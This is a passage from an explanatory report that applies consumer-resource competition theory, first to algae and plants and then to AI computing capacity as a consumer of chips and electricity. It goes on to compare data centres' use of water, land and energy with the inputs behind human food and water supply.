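More than 1,000 simulations with randomly chosen values agreed well with the reversed rule, and light and nutrient profiles from the open Pacific have roughly the assumed shape. These results support the mathematics but do not yet test competition between real species. The reversal also depends on the layer lying well inside the water. Ryabov and Blasius found that coexistence and priority effects could swap again as the layer moved up to the surface.

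Separate patches of a single resource can act like two different resources. *A Graphical-Mechanistic Approach to Spatial Resource Competition* (Haegeman and Loreau, 2015) plots the resource's level in one patch against its level in another. Two species can coexist if each does better in a different patch and the supply to the patches is balanced enough. With different consumption vectors, a priority effect occurs instead.

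Movement between the patches usually makes it harder for a species to maintain its population, because some individuals move to where they cannot replace themselves. If a species shrinks at 0.1 per day in one patch, and a tenth of the individuals in each patch move to the other each day, it has to grow at 0.05 per day in the better patch to keep its total population steady. In Haegeman and Loreau's diagram, this pushes most of the isocline outwards, so differences in how much two species move can change which one wins.

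### Consumers that add resources

The resource equation subtracts what consumers take. Some consumers put resources back or create new ones, which adds a positive term to the equation and can turn competition into facilitation, where one organism improves conditions for another. For example, bacteria leak by-products that other bacteria consume, and *The role of competition versus cooperation in microbial community coalescence* models facilitation this way.

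Koffel, Boudsocq and colleagues (2018), in *Facilitation- versus competition-driven succession*, work through the case of plants that fix nitrogen from the air. Their growth follows a modified minimum rule:

f = min[g_P(P), g_N(N) + F]

Soil phosphorus allows a growth rate of g_P, soil nitrogen allows a growth rate of g_N, and nitrogen fixation can support extra growth F. When plants die, a fraction λ of their nutrients returns to the soil.

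Suppose a plant has A's growth curves, with nitrogen as resource 2, F = 0.1, and λ = 0.8. Fixation lowers the soil nitrogen the plant needs from 4 units to 2.1. Dying plants return nitrogen at a rate of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 per unit of plant. Living plants take up less than that when the soil has less than 3 units of nitrogen, so a stand on soil this poor adds nitrogen to it.

If the bare soil has 12 units of phosphorus but only 1 of nitrogen, a small population of plants declines at 0.07 per day and dies out. A large stand on the same soil can hold nitrogen just below 3 units and persist. The supply point therefore no longer determines whether even a single species survives. In *From competition to facilitation and mutualism*, Koffel, Daufresne and Klausmeier (2021) call the conditions in which a species can persist but cannot invade from low numbers its Allee niche. They use the term niche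 facilitation for cases where one species widens the range of conditions in which another can invade or persist.

Facilitation does not necessarily lead to coexistence. In the 2018 model, strong fixers colonise bare ground and enrich it until weaker fixers can live there. The weaker fixers are better at getting phosphorus, which by then limits both, so they displace the strong fixers. The same replacement happens repeatedly. Late in the sequence, a fire or a herbivore outbreak could kill enough plants to return the site to bare ground, because the weak fixers could not re-establish themselves there.

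The model assumes that plants which fix more nitrogen are worse at getting phosphorus. Field evidence for the general pattern, in which early arrivals make later ones possible, is mixed. Koffel and colleagues cite experiments in which removing early colonists supported this pattern on rocky shores but not in abandoned fields or on carrion.

Help from other organisms can prevent coexistence. In simulations in *Environmental context alters plant–soil feedback effects on plant coexistence*, two plant species coexisted until one gained a beneficial microbe. The microbe weakened competition within that species and let it exclude the other. When each species had its own microbe, a priority effect resulted.

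### Direct harm

The diagram leaves out interference altogether. Including it requires another loss term in the consumer equation:

(1/Nᵢ) × dNᵢ/dt = fᵢ(R₁, R₂) − mᵢ − Σⱼ qᵢⱼNⱼ

The coefficient qᵢⱼ is the amount that each individual of species j adds to species i's loss rate, for example by poisoning or fighting. A consumer's break-even levels then depend on how many competitors are present. Its isocline moves as the populations change, so a fixed diagram can't show the outcome.

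At the supply point (12, 12), where the original A and B coexist, A can increase at 0.19 per day once B has settled at 2.67 individuals. If each individual of B adds 0.1 per day to A's loss rate, that rate rises by 0.27 and A declines at 0.08 per day. A dies out even though B leaves more than twice the amount of resource 2 that A would need without this harm. In this example, any harm above 0.07 per day from each individual of B is enough to exclude A. If A harms B equally, neither can invade the other, and whichever arrives first excludes the other.

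Harm within a species has the opposite effect. Suppose A and B compete only for resource 1, which has a supply level of 10. A normally holds it at 1 unit, and B needs 4. If each individual of A adds more than about 0.12 per day to the loss rate of its own species, A stays too scarce to bring the resource below 4, so B can persist.

*Intraspecific predator interference promotes biodiversity in ecosystems* (2024) takes this much further, with a model in which interference within each species allows many consumer species to live at constant numbers on one or a handful of resources. The model also reproduces the S-shaped curves that ecologists get when they rank the species in a community by abundance. This match is fairly weak evidence for the mechanism, because models in which all species are ecologically identical also reproduce several large-scale patterns, as Altieri notes.

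Gause's experiments, in which waste products affected both the yeasts and *Paramecium*, are older and more direct evidence that interference matters.

### Requirements that evolve

R* and the consumption vector are constants in the equations, but natural selection can change them. Competition often makes species less alike, because individuals gain an advantage by using something their rivals do not. This works for foods that can replace each other but not for essential resources, because no consumer can give up either one.

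A and B may instead evolve to become more alike. When the two coexist, A has spare resource 1, so selection favours any change that lets A live on less of resource 2, even if A then needs more of resource 1. B is under the opposite pressure. Suppose a trade-off keeps the product of each species' two break-even levels at 4. A can then move from (1, 4) towards (2, 2), and B from (4, 1) towards the same point, as each improves at using the resource its competitor used better. The generalist C, which displaced both of them in the earlier three-species example, was already at that point.

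Abrams made this prediction in 1987, and Fox and Vasseur developed it in 2008. *Adaptive dynamics of resource use traits under resource competition* (Vasseur and Fox, 2009) compared the best traits for a species living alone with those for a species facing a competitor. The competitors always converged when both resources were essential. When the resources could partly replace each other, they converged only if a mixed diet was beneficial enough. While converging, a population could come close to extinction and then recover.

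Bernhardt and colleagues tested how requirements evolve in *The evolution of competitive ability for essential resources*. They started with five populations of the green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, four grown from single cells and one genetically mixed. They put each population into seven small chemostats with different conditions, including scarce nitrogen, scarce phosphorus, low light and high salt. Contamination ruined three of the 35 cultures, leaving 32 after 285 days, or about 285 generations. The researchers then grew ancestors and descendants under the same conditions and estimated their requirements at a loss rate of 0.56 per day.

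| What was scarce | Change in the requirement for it, across five populations |
|---|---|
| Phosphorus | Fell in all five, by 43% to 85% |
| Nitrogen | Fell in two (14% and 34%), rose in one (47%), no change in two |
| Light | Rose in two (12% and 28%), no change in three |

The phosphorus result is strong because all five populations improved greatly. The nitrogen and light results show that scarcity does not reliably produce a better competitor within this time. The ancestors may already have been close to their limits for both.

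The convergence argument assumes that getting better at using one resource makes a species worse at using another, and that consumption vectors stay fixed. Neither assumption held for these algae. Changes in their requirements for different resources either went in the same direction or were unrelated. Their consumption also changed. All the populations short of nitrogen came to contain more nitrogen relative to phosphorus, and four of the five short of phosphorus came to contain less. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that the theory may need revising, though they allow that trade-offs might appear once the algae have used up the easy improvements. Comparisons between distantly related species of algae do show trade-offs.

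They did find a trade-off between growing quickly when a resource was plentiful and surviving when it was scarce, as with D and A. The trade-off was weak, accounting for 11% to 30% of the variation depending on the resource.

Using the measured traits, the researchers then predicted competition for nitrogen and phosphorus.

| Predicted outcome | Ancestors (10 pairs) | After selection (698 pairs) |
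|---|---|---|
| Stable coexistence | 10% | 28% |
| Priority effect | 40% | 20% |
| Exclusion | 50% | 52% |

Coexistence appears to become more common, but ten pairs are too few to establish how common it was before. It is more certain that individual predictions changed. For example, two descendants of the same ancestor, one selected in low light and the other in high salt, had diverged enough that they were predicted to coexist at some supply levels, although neither was predicted to coexist with the ancestor. Nobody grew the evolved populations together, so these results are predictions from the diagram.

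### How long exclusion takes

The diagram shows where populations end up but not how long they take to get there. At the supply point (6, 14), where A displaces B, a small remnant of B halves about every ten days. At (6.9, 13.1), just outside the wedge, it halves about every 110 days. If the same rates applied per year instead of per day, as they might for a slow-growing plant, each halving at this second point would take more than a century.

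An unstable balance can also last for a while. If A's and B's consumption vectors are swapped, an imbalance between the two species near (4, 4) takes about 12 days to grow tenfold, so a difference of one part in a thousand would stay hard to notice for several weeks. If the species were more alike, with A using 2.1 units of resource 1 and 1.9 of resource 2 and B the reverse, tenfold growth would take about 120 days. An observer could easily mistake either case for stable coexistence. An observer could also wrongly conclude that X, Y and Z can't coexist, since each declines during part of every cycle.

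Slow exclusion also leaves time for evolution to change the result. At (6.9, 13.1), A leaves 3.87 units of resource 1 and B needs 4, so B would survive if its requirement fell by just over 3%. The algae short of phosphorus cut their requirement by at least 43% over 285 generations. At these loss rates, that many generations would take roughly 800 days, and B would by then be down to less than 1% of its starting numbers. But the much smaller change B needs might well come early enough to save it.

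## AI systems as consumers of electricity and chips

Tilman's diagram requires a population, a growth rate, a loss rate and the proportion in which the population uses two resources. These are easy to identify for algae, but for AI systems they are partly a matter of choice, and what we count as the population affects the other three.

### What to count

The most useful measure of the AI population is installed computing capacity, meaning the capacity of all the AI chips that are plugged in and working. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the newsletter ChinaTalk, measures this in H100-equivalents, after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. A chip's value is the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second divided by the number an H100 can perform. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for the research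 group Epoch AI, puts Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76 and Nvidia's newer B200 at about 2.5. ChinaTalk cautions that operations per second are an incomplete measure because they leave out factors such as memory, which is important below.

For competition over resources, capacity is a better measure of AI than the number of models or running copies. A model is a file of numbers that uses no electricity until somebody runs it, and a company could keep the same few models for a year while doubling the hardware that runs them. Counting running copies is better than counting models, but the number of copies a chip can run depends on the model's size, so replacing a large model with a small one could multiply the copies in a data centre without changing what it consumes. Copies that serve users also account for only part of AI's electricity use. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*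 divides AI's power demand about equally between training, experiments and inference, which is the running of finished models. Someone who wanted to know how many artificial minds there are might still prefer to count copies.

The other terms then translate as follows.

| Term in the model | Algae | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Cells | Installed capacity |
| Growth | Cell division | New hardware switched on |
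| Loss | Death and washout | Hardware retired |
| Resource 1 | Phosphate | AI chips, including their memory |
| Resource 2 | Silicate | Electricity at a site ready to use it |
| Consumption vector | Silicate used per unit of phosphate | Electricity used per chip |

The loss rate is the least certain of these. The calculations below assume that hardware lasts five years on average, so m is 0.2 per year.

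### Power per chip

Nvidia rates the H100 chip at up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts such chips' share of a data centre's electricity use at about 40%, with the rest going to cooling, networking and other equipment. At that share, a data centre needs about 1.75 kilowatts (kW) for each H100 and about 2.5 kW for each B200, which Nvidia rates at about 1,000 watts.

Figures for whole sites are similar. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), xAI's Colossus supercomputer had 200,000 chips and required about 300 megawatts (MW) in March 2025, or 1.5 kW per chip. The paper equates this to the electricity use of 250,000 households, or 1.25 households per chip. Cottier and Bye estimate that about 113,000 chips are operating at Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power of their computing equipment at 170 MW, excluding cooling, which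 is also 1.5 kW per chip.

A chip enters the population once but draws electricity for as long as it runs. An H100 at 1.75 kW uses about 15 megawatt-hours a year, or 77 over five years. The consumption vector for a steady population of H100s is therefore one chip for every 77 megawatt-hours.

### The corner, and how better chips move it

Electricity and chips are essential resources because computing requires both. The isocline's axes are the number of chips delivered per year and the power available, each divided by the number of chips installed. A fleet of H100s can maintain its size only if it gets at least 0.2 new chips a year and 1.75 kW per installed chip, so its isocline is an L with its corner at (0.2, 1.75). If the fleet gets 0.5 new chips a year per installed chip but still only 1.75 kW, the operators can replace the chips that wear out, but the extra chips go unused because there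 is no power for them.

These axes show how much of each resource is available per installed chip, whereas Tilman's show how much consumers leave in the water. If total supply is fixed, both amounts shrink in proportion as the fleet grows, and the point moves straight towards the origin until it meets the L. Which arm it meets depends on whether there is more or less than 8.75 kW of power for each chip delivered per year. One chip delivered each year keeps five H100s in service, and together those five need 8.75 kW.

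Suppose manufacturers deliver 10 million H100s a year, data centres can get 50 gigawatts (GW), and 10 million chips are already running. There are 5 kW for each chip delivered per year, so electricity will eventually limit the fleet to about 29 million chips. But the existing chips use only 17.5 GW, so chip deliveries limit the fleet's growth for about three years, until the power runs out. As with the alga at supply point (3, 11), one resource limits early growth and the other limits the final population. A chip shortage during a boom is therefore weak evidence about what would limit AI in the long run.

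Better chips move the corner towards the origin. The next table shows what each type of hardware needs to maintain one H100-equivalent of capacity.

| Hardware | New chips per year | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.26 | about 2.1 kW, before cooling |
| Nvidia H100 | 0.20 | 1.75 kW |
| Nvidia B200 | 0.08 | 1.0 kW |

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that performance per watt rose 34% a year, so the same computing capacity needed a quarter less power each year. Epoch AI's more recent figure for AI hardware is roughly 40% a year.

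None of this has reduced AI's electricity use. The power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year while their efficiency improved. In the example above, replacing H100s with B200s would let 50 GW support 50 million H100-equivalents instead of 29 million, but a fleet that grew to that size would still use all 50 GW. Likewise, an alga that comes to need less phosphate draws it down to a lower R*.

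The choice between types of hardware also rounds the corner slightly. A site with 1.75 MW can run 1,000 H100s or 700 B200s, and the B200s give it 75% more capacity. A company that cannot get more power can therefore grow by buying newer chips. But all chips need electricity, and this option runs out once the newest chips fill every site.

### Which resource has been short

One could test whether chips or electricity limits a company by offering it one more chip and seeing whether it had enough electricity to run it. The public evidence is less direct and consists mostly of executives' remarks and analysts' forecasts.

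Remarks by technology executives suggest that the bottleneck moved from chips to powered buildings during 2025. Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity* collects several of them. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was out of GPUs, the most common type of AI chip. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* quotes Satya Nadella of Microsoft as saying that by October he was short of "warm shells", buildings with power ready for the chips to plug into, rather than chips. In February 2026 Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company, named power, land and supply chains as constraints.

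A month later, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that the industry now lacked factories for advanced chips and memory, after earlier constraints in chip packaging and data-centre power. The main AI chip designs were all moving to the same manufacturing process, N3, at the Taiwanese company TSMC. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC had no cleanroom space left for more machines, and they expected it to fall short of demand for two years.

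Chipmakers could supply some of the chips by making fewer for consumer devices. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if TSMC moved a quarter of its 2026 smartphone wafers on this process to AI, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips. But those chips would also need memory, which was the next constraint. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory.

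Chips are at least two essential resources, processors and memory, and the scarcer one sets the number of working units. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, expects memory to stay scarce for some time and cites industry forecasts of shortages through at least 2027. Its *AI Has a Memory Problem* reports that SK Hynix, the leading producer of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), had sold its entire 2026 output. A new memory factory costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to start up.

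In autumn 2026 the debate returned to electricity shortages. The Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant reported a warning from Morgan Stanley analysts that the industry was making more chips than it had room to install. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) gives the details in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, a Chinese article on the column. Morgan Stanley expected that by 2028 American data-centre developers would be short of about a third of the power needed for the chip sales it forecast. Half of the large projects announced in 2026 had not started construction. Developers lacked equipment, workers, permits and gas turbines, and faced long waits for grid connections. AI companies held nearly $350 billion of assets that were not yet in use.

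These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Chiam and colleagues were writing mainly about 2026 and 2027, and Morgan Stanley's figure is for 2028. If chip output grows faster than grids do, one would expect a chip shortage followed by a power shortage, as in the example with 10 million chips a year. Conditions also vary between sites, so Microsoft can lack power for the chips it has while another company is short of chips.

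Much of the evidence is also ambiguous. Chiam and colleagues point out that rental prices were still rising for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, even though these were almost two generations old. That proves that working capacity was scarce, but the rental price of a chip in a data centre also covers its power supply, so a shortage of either chips or power would raise it. Sold-out memory is better evidence of a chip shortage, though buyers may have ordered it for buildings that will open late. The $350 billion of unused assets suggests a power shortage, but some of it may be hardware waiting the usual few months for installation.

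The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published its annual outlook in November 2026. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, concluded from it that power grids, not chips, were the real bottleneck. The report counted 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, roughly Britain's peak demand. 东方财富网 (Eastmoney) reported in *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) that the planned data centres in some of the main growth markets would together need more power than those markets' current peak demand.

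Epoch AI has been more sceptical about power limits, arguing in a December 2025 essay that power was less of a bottleneck in the United States than most people thought. Its *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* similarly concludes that supplying power to a hypothetical national project would not be a bottleneck "compared to chips for a while". In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply.

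Cost is one reason to take this view seriously. The hardware for Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion. Running it at 300 MW all year, at an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, would cost about $210 million, or 3% of that. A company that has spent that much on hardware can afford to pay several times the usual price for electricity, for instance by installing its own generators. Paying more does not always bring power sooner, however, and Bu reports that orders for on-site generators were piling up too. CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* argues instead that power could limit American innovation.

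Chips and their memory seem to have been the main limit on worldwide AI capacity in 2026, while electricity was the limit at many American sites. By 2028, electricity could well be the main limit in the United States if chip factories expand as planned and Morgan Stanley is right about the grid.

### China and the United States as two supply points

The two arms differ more clearly between countries than between years. *The Mirror Scarcity*, a 2026 article on a University of Washington website, describes the United States as short of power and China as short of chips. It puts China's generating capacity at about 3,400 GW, including about 370 GW added in 2024. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, also treat electricity as the resource in which China leads.

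Horinger is an example of how little this helps without chips. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate how much heat the site's rooftop cooling units could remove, and from that how much computing equipment the buildings could hold. They used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and the top of the range is only about an eighth. Horinger is still probably one of the largest AI sites in China.

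Huawei had sold about 1.5 million chips of the two types used at Horinger by the end of March 2026. At 1.5 kW each, they would together draw about 2.3 GW before cooling, less than 1% of the generating capacity China added in 2024. Wind and solar plants run only part of the time, but even so, electricity is far from being the limiting resource for these chips. China is far out along the vertical arm of the L, where more power adds no computing capacity.

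The chip shortage is partly due to US export controls, which restrict what China can buy and what Huawei can manufacture. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the number of chips by the performance of each and find that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. In a longer report, Epoch AI identifies memory as the tightest constraint. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2026, and Epoch AI expects this ratio to fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese production grows. By then, Huawei's weaker performance per chip should matter more. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM that year, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

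Plentiful electricity lets China use hardware that would be a poor choice elsewhere. Epoch AI projects that the next new building at Horinger, due in early 2028, will add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 MW. That is about 3.6 kW per H100-equivalent before cooling, over three times the B200's figure with cooling included. The comparison may be a little unfair to Huawei because it counts only 8-bit operations, but an American company short of power would be unlikely to want these chips.

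In the United States, the problem is how fast the power supply can grow. According to the AI company Anthropic, electricity demand there grew by less than 1% a year on average for two decades. In 2025, Anthropic expected the country's AI sector to need at least 50 GW by 2028. Epoch AI had put American AI capacity in 2025 at about 5 GW, so this would be a tenfold increase in about three years. But the 5 GW estimate is uncertain. It was based on the assumption that the United States had half of the world's AI capacity, and Epoch AI later put the world total at about 30 GW by the end of 2025, which would make the American half 15 GW. Forecasts of the power shortfall are at least as uncertain. *The Mirror Scarcity* attributes to Morgan Stanley a forecast of a 47 GW shortfall in 2028, nearly as much as Anthropic expected the whole sector to need.

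If Morgan Stanley's later forecast is right and a third of the required power is missing, the United States will be on the horizontal arm by 2028, where electricity is the limiting resource. More chips would then add capacity only by replacing less efficient ones. In China, more chips would add capacity almost immediately.

The two supply points are not fully separate, because computing can cross borders more easily than chips or electricity can. This lets AI companies come close to getting their chips and electricity from different places, whereas an alga must get its phosphate and silicate from the same lake. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that China has remote access to foreign cloud computing worth about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is 12 times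 Horinger's capacity, and the electricity for it comes from other countries' grids. Bu mentions that American companies could also move capacity to countries with more renewable power.

### Durable chips and the decisions of investors

Algae die or wash out at a rate set by their surroundings, whereas owners decide when to retire a chip based on what is scarce. When new chips are hard to get, it pays to keep old ones, as the rising rents for Hopper chips suggest. Keeping hardware for seven years instead of five would cut the number of replacements that a fleet of constant size needs each year by 29%. When power is scarce, it can pay to scrap working chips early and give their electricity to more efficient ones. According to Bu, energy analysts at BloombergNEF suggest this for existing data centres. The loss rate m, a constant in Tilman's equations, therefore falls in a chip shortage and rises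 in a power shortage, and the corner of the L moves with it.

Chips' durability also makes shortages less destructive. Algae without phosphate stop dividing and their population shrinks, but chips without electricity sit idle and can start again when the power returns. Cutting the power to a data centre immediately reduces the population of working chips without destroying them.

AI computing capacity also grows differently from a population in the model. There, a population with more than enough of both resources always grows in proportion to its own size. AI chips do not reproduce, so capacity grows only when investors pay for it, which depends on the profits they expect. CSIS expects four American technology companies to raise their annual spending on AI-capable data centres from $217 billion in 2024 to roughly $650 billion in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion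 on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Revenue from existing capacity pays for some of the new capacity, which loosely resembles reproduction, but much of the money comes from lenders and shareholders.

One can add their decisions to the minimum rule as a third term:

growth = min[what chips allow, what power allows, what investors will pay for] − m

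In 2025 and 2026 the third term was mostly the largest, so the shortage of chips or power limited growth. That could change. Bu reports that borrowing costs were rising and lenders were becoming more cautious, and Nvidia lists shortages of capital, land, power and buildings among the risks to its business. If investors stopped buying, a fleet with a loss rate of 0.2 would shrink by about 18% a year, regardless of the supply of electricity and chips.

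## What food and water share with electricity and chips

The needs of humans and AI systems overlap mainly in the land, fresh water and energy used to supply food, water, electricity and chips. People also use electricity and chips directly. How strongly the two populations compete depends on how much of each input they take and where they take it.

### The shared inputs

About 95% of food comes from land, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's release *SOLAW 2025 launched today* (2025). Crops also need sunlight, water and fertilizer, and manufacturers make most nitrogen fertilizer from natural gas. Pumping and treating tap water takes electricity. Most power plants that run on coal, gas or uranium need cooling water, while solar farms need land. Chip factories use a lot of electricity, rinse silicon wafers in extremely pure water, and depend on minerals such as gallium.

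| Upstream input | Food | Drinking water | Electricity | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Fields and pasture | Reservoirs | Solar farms, mines, energy crops | Very little |
| Sunlight | Crops | None | Solar panels | None |
| Fresh water | Irrigation | The product itself | Cooling, hydropower | Rinsing wafers |
| Fuel and electricity | Fertilizer, tractors, pumps | Pumping and treatment | Gas, coal, uranium | Running the factory |
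| Minerals | Phosphate, potash | Very little | Copper | Silicon, gallium, copper |

Fresh water and energy are in every column. That makes competition possible but not inevitable, since a farm and a chip factory compete for water only if they draw on the same river or aquifer and it runs short. This happened in Taiwan during the 2021 drought, when the government stopped irrigating many rice fields while chip factories kept running.

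The overlap also depends on how people generate the electricity. Switching from coal to bioenergy (burning crops, wood or farm waste) cuts carbon emissions by 70% on average but increases water use more than thirtyfold and land use a hundredfold, according to UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), a press release on a United Nations University report. A data centre running on energy crops would compete with food production far more directly than one running on coal.

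Farming accounted for only 2.5% of the world's final energy use in 2022, according to REN21's *Renewables in Agriculture* (2025). That figure excludes fertilizer production, which energy statistics count under industry. Because farming's share is so small, AI would have to make energy much scarcer or more expensive before farmers ran short of it, though gas prices do affect the cost of fertilizer.

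### Global shares

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and will use 950 TWh in 2030. The full report it summarises, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), puts these amounts at about 1.7% of world electricity demand in 2025 and 3% in 2030.

The best recent figures for water and land come from the United Nations University report *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026). Its electricity estimate for 2025 is 448 TWh, slightly lower than the IEA's. Stanway's Reuters summary, *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030*, gives the water consumed in 2025 as 4.5 trillion litres (4.5 cubic kilometres) and the land footprint as 6,900 square kilometres. Both figures are projected to roughly double by 2030.

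The next table compares these amounts with world totals. The water and land shares for 2030 use today's totals.

| Input | Data centres, 2025 | Compared with | Share in 2025 | Share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 485 TWh | World demand | 1.7% | 3% |
| Fresh water | 4.5 km³ | World withdrawals, 3,918 km³ | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Land | 6,900 km² | World cropland, 16 million km² | 0.04% | 0.09% |

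These figures cover all kinds of data centres, including those that store photographs and process payments. Stanway reports that AI accounted for a fifth of data centres' electricity in 2025 and may account for 40% in 2030. The 2025 share could well be too low. Epoch AI estimated that AI capacity was 30 GW at the end of 2025. Running at full power for a year, that capacity would use 263 TWh, more than half of the IEA's total for all data centres. Much of it was new and had run for only a few months, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it.

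### Water for data centres and water for crops

Farming is by far the largest user of fresh water. FAO's *Agricultural water management* puts its share of withdrawals at 72%, mostly for irrigation. Voronoi, a data graphics site, uses FAO figures that put it at 69% of 3,918 cubic kilometres a year. That is about 2,700 cubic kilometres, or 600 times what data centres consumed in 2025.

The comparison is a little unfair to farmers because some irrigation water drains back into rivers and aquifers. *Ways to minimise water use related to AI operations* distinguishes withdrawal, which is all the water taken from a source, from consumption, which is only the part that evaporates or otherwise does not return. If half of all irrigation water drained back, farming would still consume 300 times as much water as data centres.

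UNRIC's press release compares data centres' water footprint in 2030, 9.3 trillion litres, with the basic domestic needs of all 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa. It does so correctly, but at only about 20 litres per person per day. Farms worldwide withdraw about 900 litres per person per day. At that rate, 9.3 trillion litres would supply the farms that feed about 28 million people, or twice that number if half of the irrigation water returns to its source. People therefore need water mostly to grow food, and data centres would have to use far more water than they do now to affect world food production through irrigation.

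Most of the water data centres use is consumed elsewhere, much of it by the power plants that generate their electricity. The World Bank says this indirect use can be 80% or more of the total. Estimates that count only cooling at the data centre are much lower. The consultancy Rystad Energy expects this direct use to reach 644 billion litres in 2030, about three times its current level, according to Down To Earth's *Data centre water consumption could triple to 644 billion litres by 2030*. That is about 7% of the United Nations University figure for the same year. When two estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, the reason may be that only one includes the power plants.

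### Land for data centres, solar farms and crops

FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025) reports about 1,600 million hectares of cropland worldwide, out of 4,800 million hectares of farmland. Cropland grew by 78 million hectares between 2001 and 2023. At that rate, about ten weeks of cropland growth equals the entire land footprint of data centres in 2025.

The buildings take up very little of the land that data centres need. *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025), an article for the International Monetary Fund, describes a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi that covers 26 square kilometres (10 square miles). To run that campus at full power, a solar farm with a fairly typical yield of 0.6 gigawatt-hours per hectare per year would have to cover about 730 square kilometres, 28 times the area of the campus.

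At the same yield, supplying all the world's data centres would take about 8,100 square kilometres of solar farms in 2025 and about 16,000 in 2030. The 2030 area equals 0.1% of the world's cropland, and only part of it would be on cropland. *Global Land‐Water Competition and Synergy Between Solar Energy and Agriculture* (Curioni, 2025) compared a map of existing solar plants with maps of land use and found that 13% to 16% of ground-mounted plants had replaced cropland. The share seems to be higher in the United States, where a study of more than 700 solar farms found that 38% stood on former cropland, according to Energy Central's *US study maps utility-scale solar land use with new AI framework*.

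Solar panels and crops can also share a field. Curioni simulated how 22 unirrigated crops would respond to shade, and found that they could keep their yields under panels on 22% to 35% of the area where they grow. The model is global and has large uncertainties, but it suggests that a hectare of panels doesn't have to displace a hectare of food production.

Researchers have also modelled food prices in a scenario where 80% of new solar farms replace cropland. Maize then costs 9.6% more, soybeans 8.8% and wheat 18.4%, according to pv magazine. Wheat prices rise most because wheat tends to grow where solar potential is high. The researchers consider such a high share of cropland unlikely, and data centres would be responsible for only part of the solar expansion behind these increases.

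Humans and AI would compete seriously for land only if AI grew enormously. Solar panels for data centres would cover a tenth of the world's cropland only if the data centres used about 96,000 TWh a year, more than three times the electricity the whole world uses today.

Minerals are a similar case, except for gallium, and few people would go hungry if gallium ran short. Van de Graaf cites IEA estimates that data centres could account for 2% of world demand for copper and silicon in 2030, but more than a tenth of demand for gallium.

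### Local shares

World averages are of little use for electricity and water, because neither is easy to move very far. The share that matters for electricity is usually that of a regional grid, and for water it is that of a river basin or an aquifer.

In Ireland, data centres used 21% of metered electricity in 2023, more than all urban households, according to UNRIC. The grid operator has paused new data centre approvals around Dublin until 2028. In Virginia, which has the largest cluster in the United States, data centres use about a quarter of the state's power, according to Van de Graaf. He adds that AI accounts for less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand this decade, but data centres could account for nearly half of the growth in the United States and Japan.

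Developers are building large AI data centres near cities. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of slides for the IEA, counts 21 under construction in the United States, 19 of them within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. These cities often share a grid with the data centres.

Water use is concentrated too. Van de Graaf reports that two-thirds of new American data centres since 2022 have been built in water-stressed regions, and that cooling can take millions of gallons a day. One million gallons a day, or about 1.4 million cubic metres a year, would irrigate roughly 200 hectares of crops, the area of a single large farm. It would also supply the households of a town of about 25,000 people at 150 litres per person per day. So a data centre's water use can be trivial compared with a region's agriculture and still matter a great deal to a nearby town, particularly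 in a dry summer when everyone needs more.

The best-known cases vary in how strongly they support the claim that data centres compete with people for water. UNRIC reports that data centres in Querétaro, Mexico, are drawing on water supplies during prolonged droughts, which is actual competition. In Uruguay, a 2023 drought made Montevideo's tap water unsafe to drink while a company was planning a water-intensive data centre. The planned centre had not used any of that water, so the case shows only how little the city had to spare.

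Kaveh Madani, who led the United Nations University investigation, told Reuters that AI "will not simply 'run out' of water or electricity worldwide", but that badly planned data centres could add to existing pressures in particular places. The figures support both claims.

Food is different because it can be shipped. If a data centre took the water or land of every farm in one valley, people there could still buy food grown elsewhere, provided they could afford it. Local competition for farm inputs therefore threatens farmers' livelihoods much sooner than it threatens anyone's food supply.

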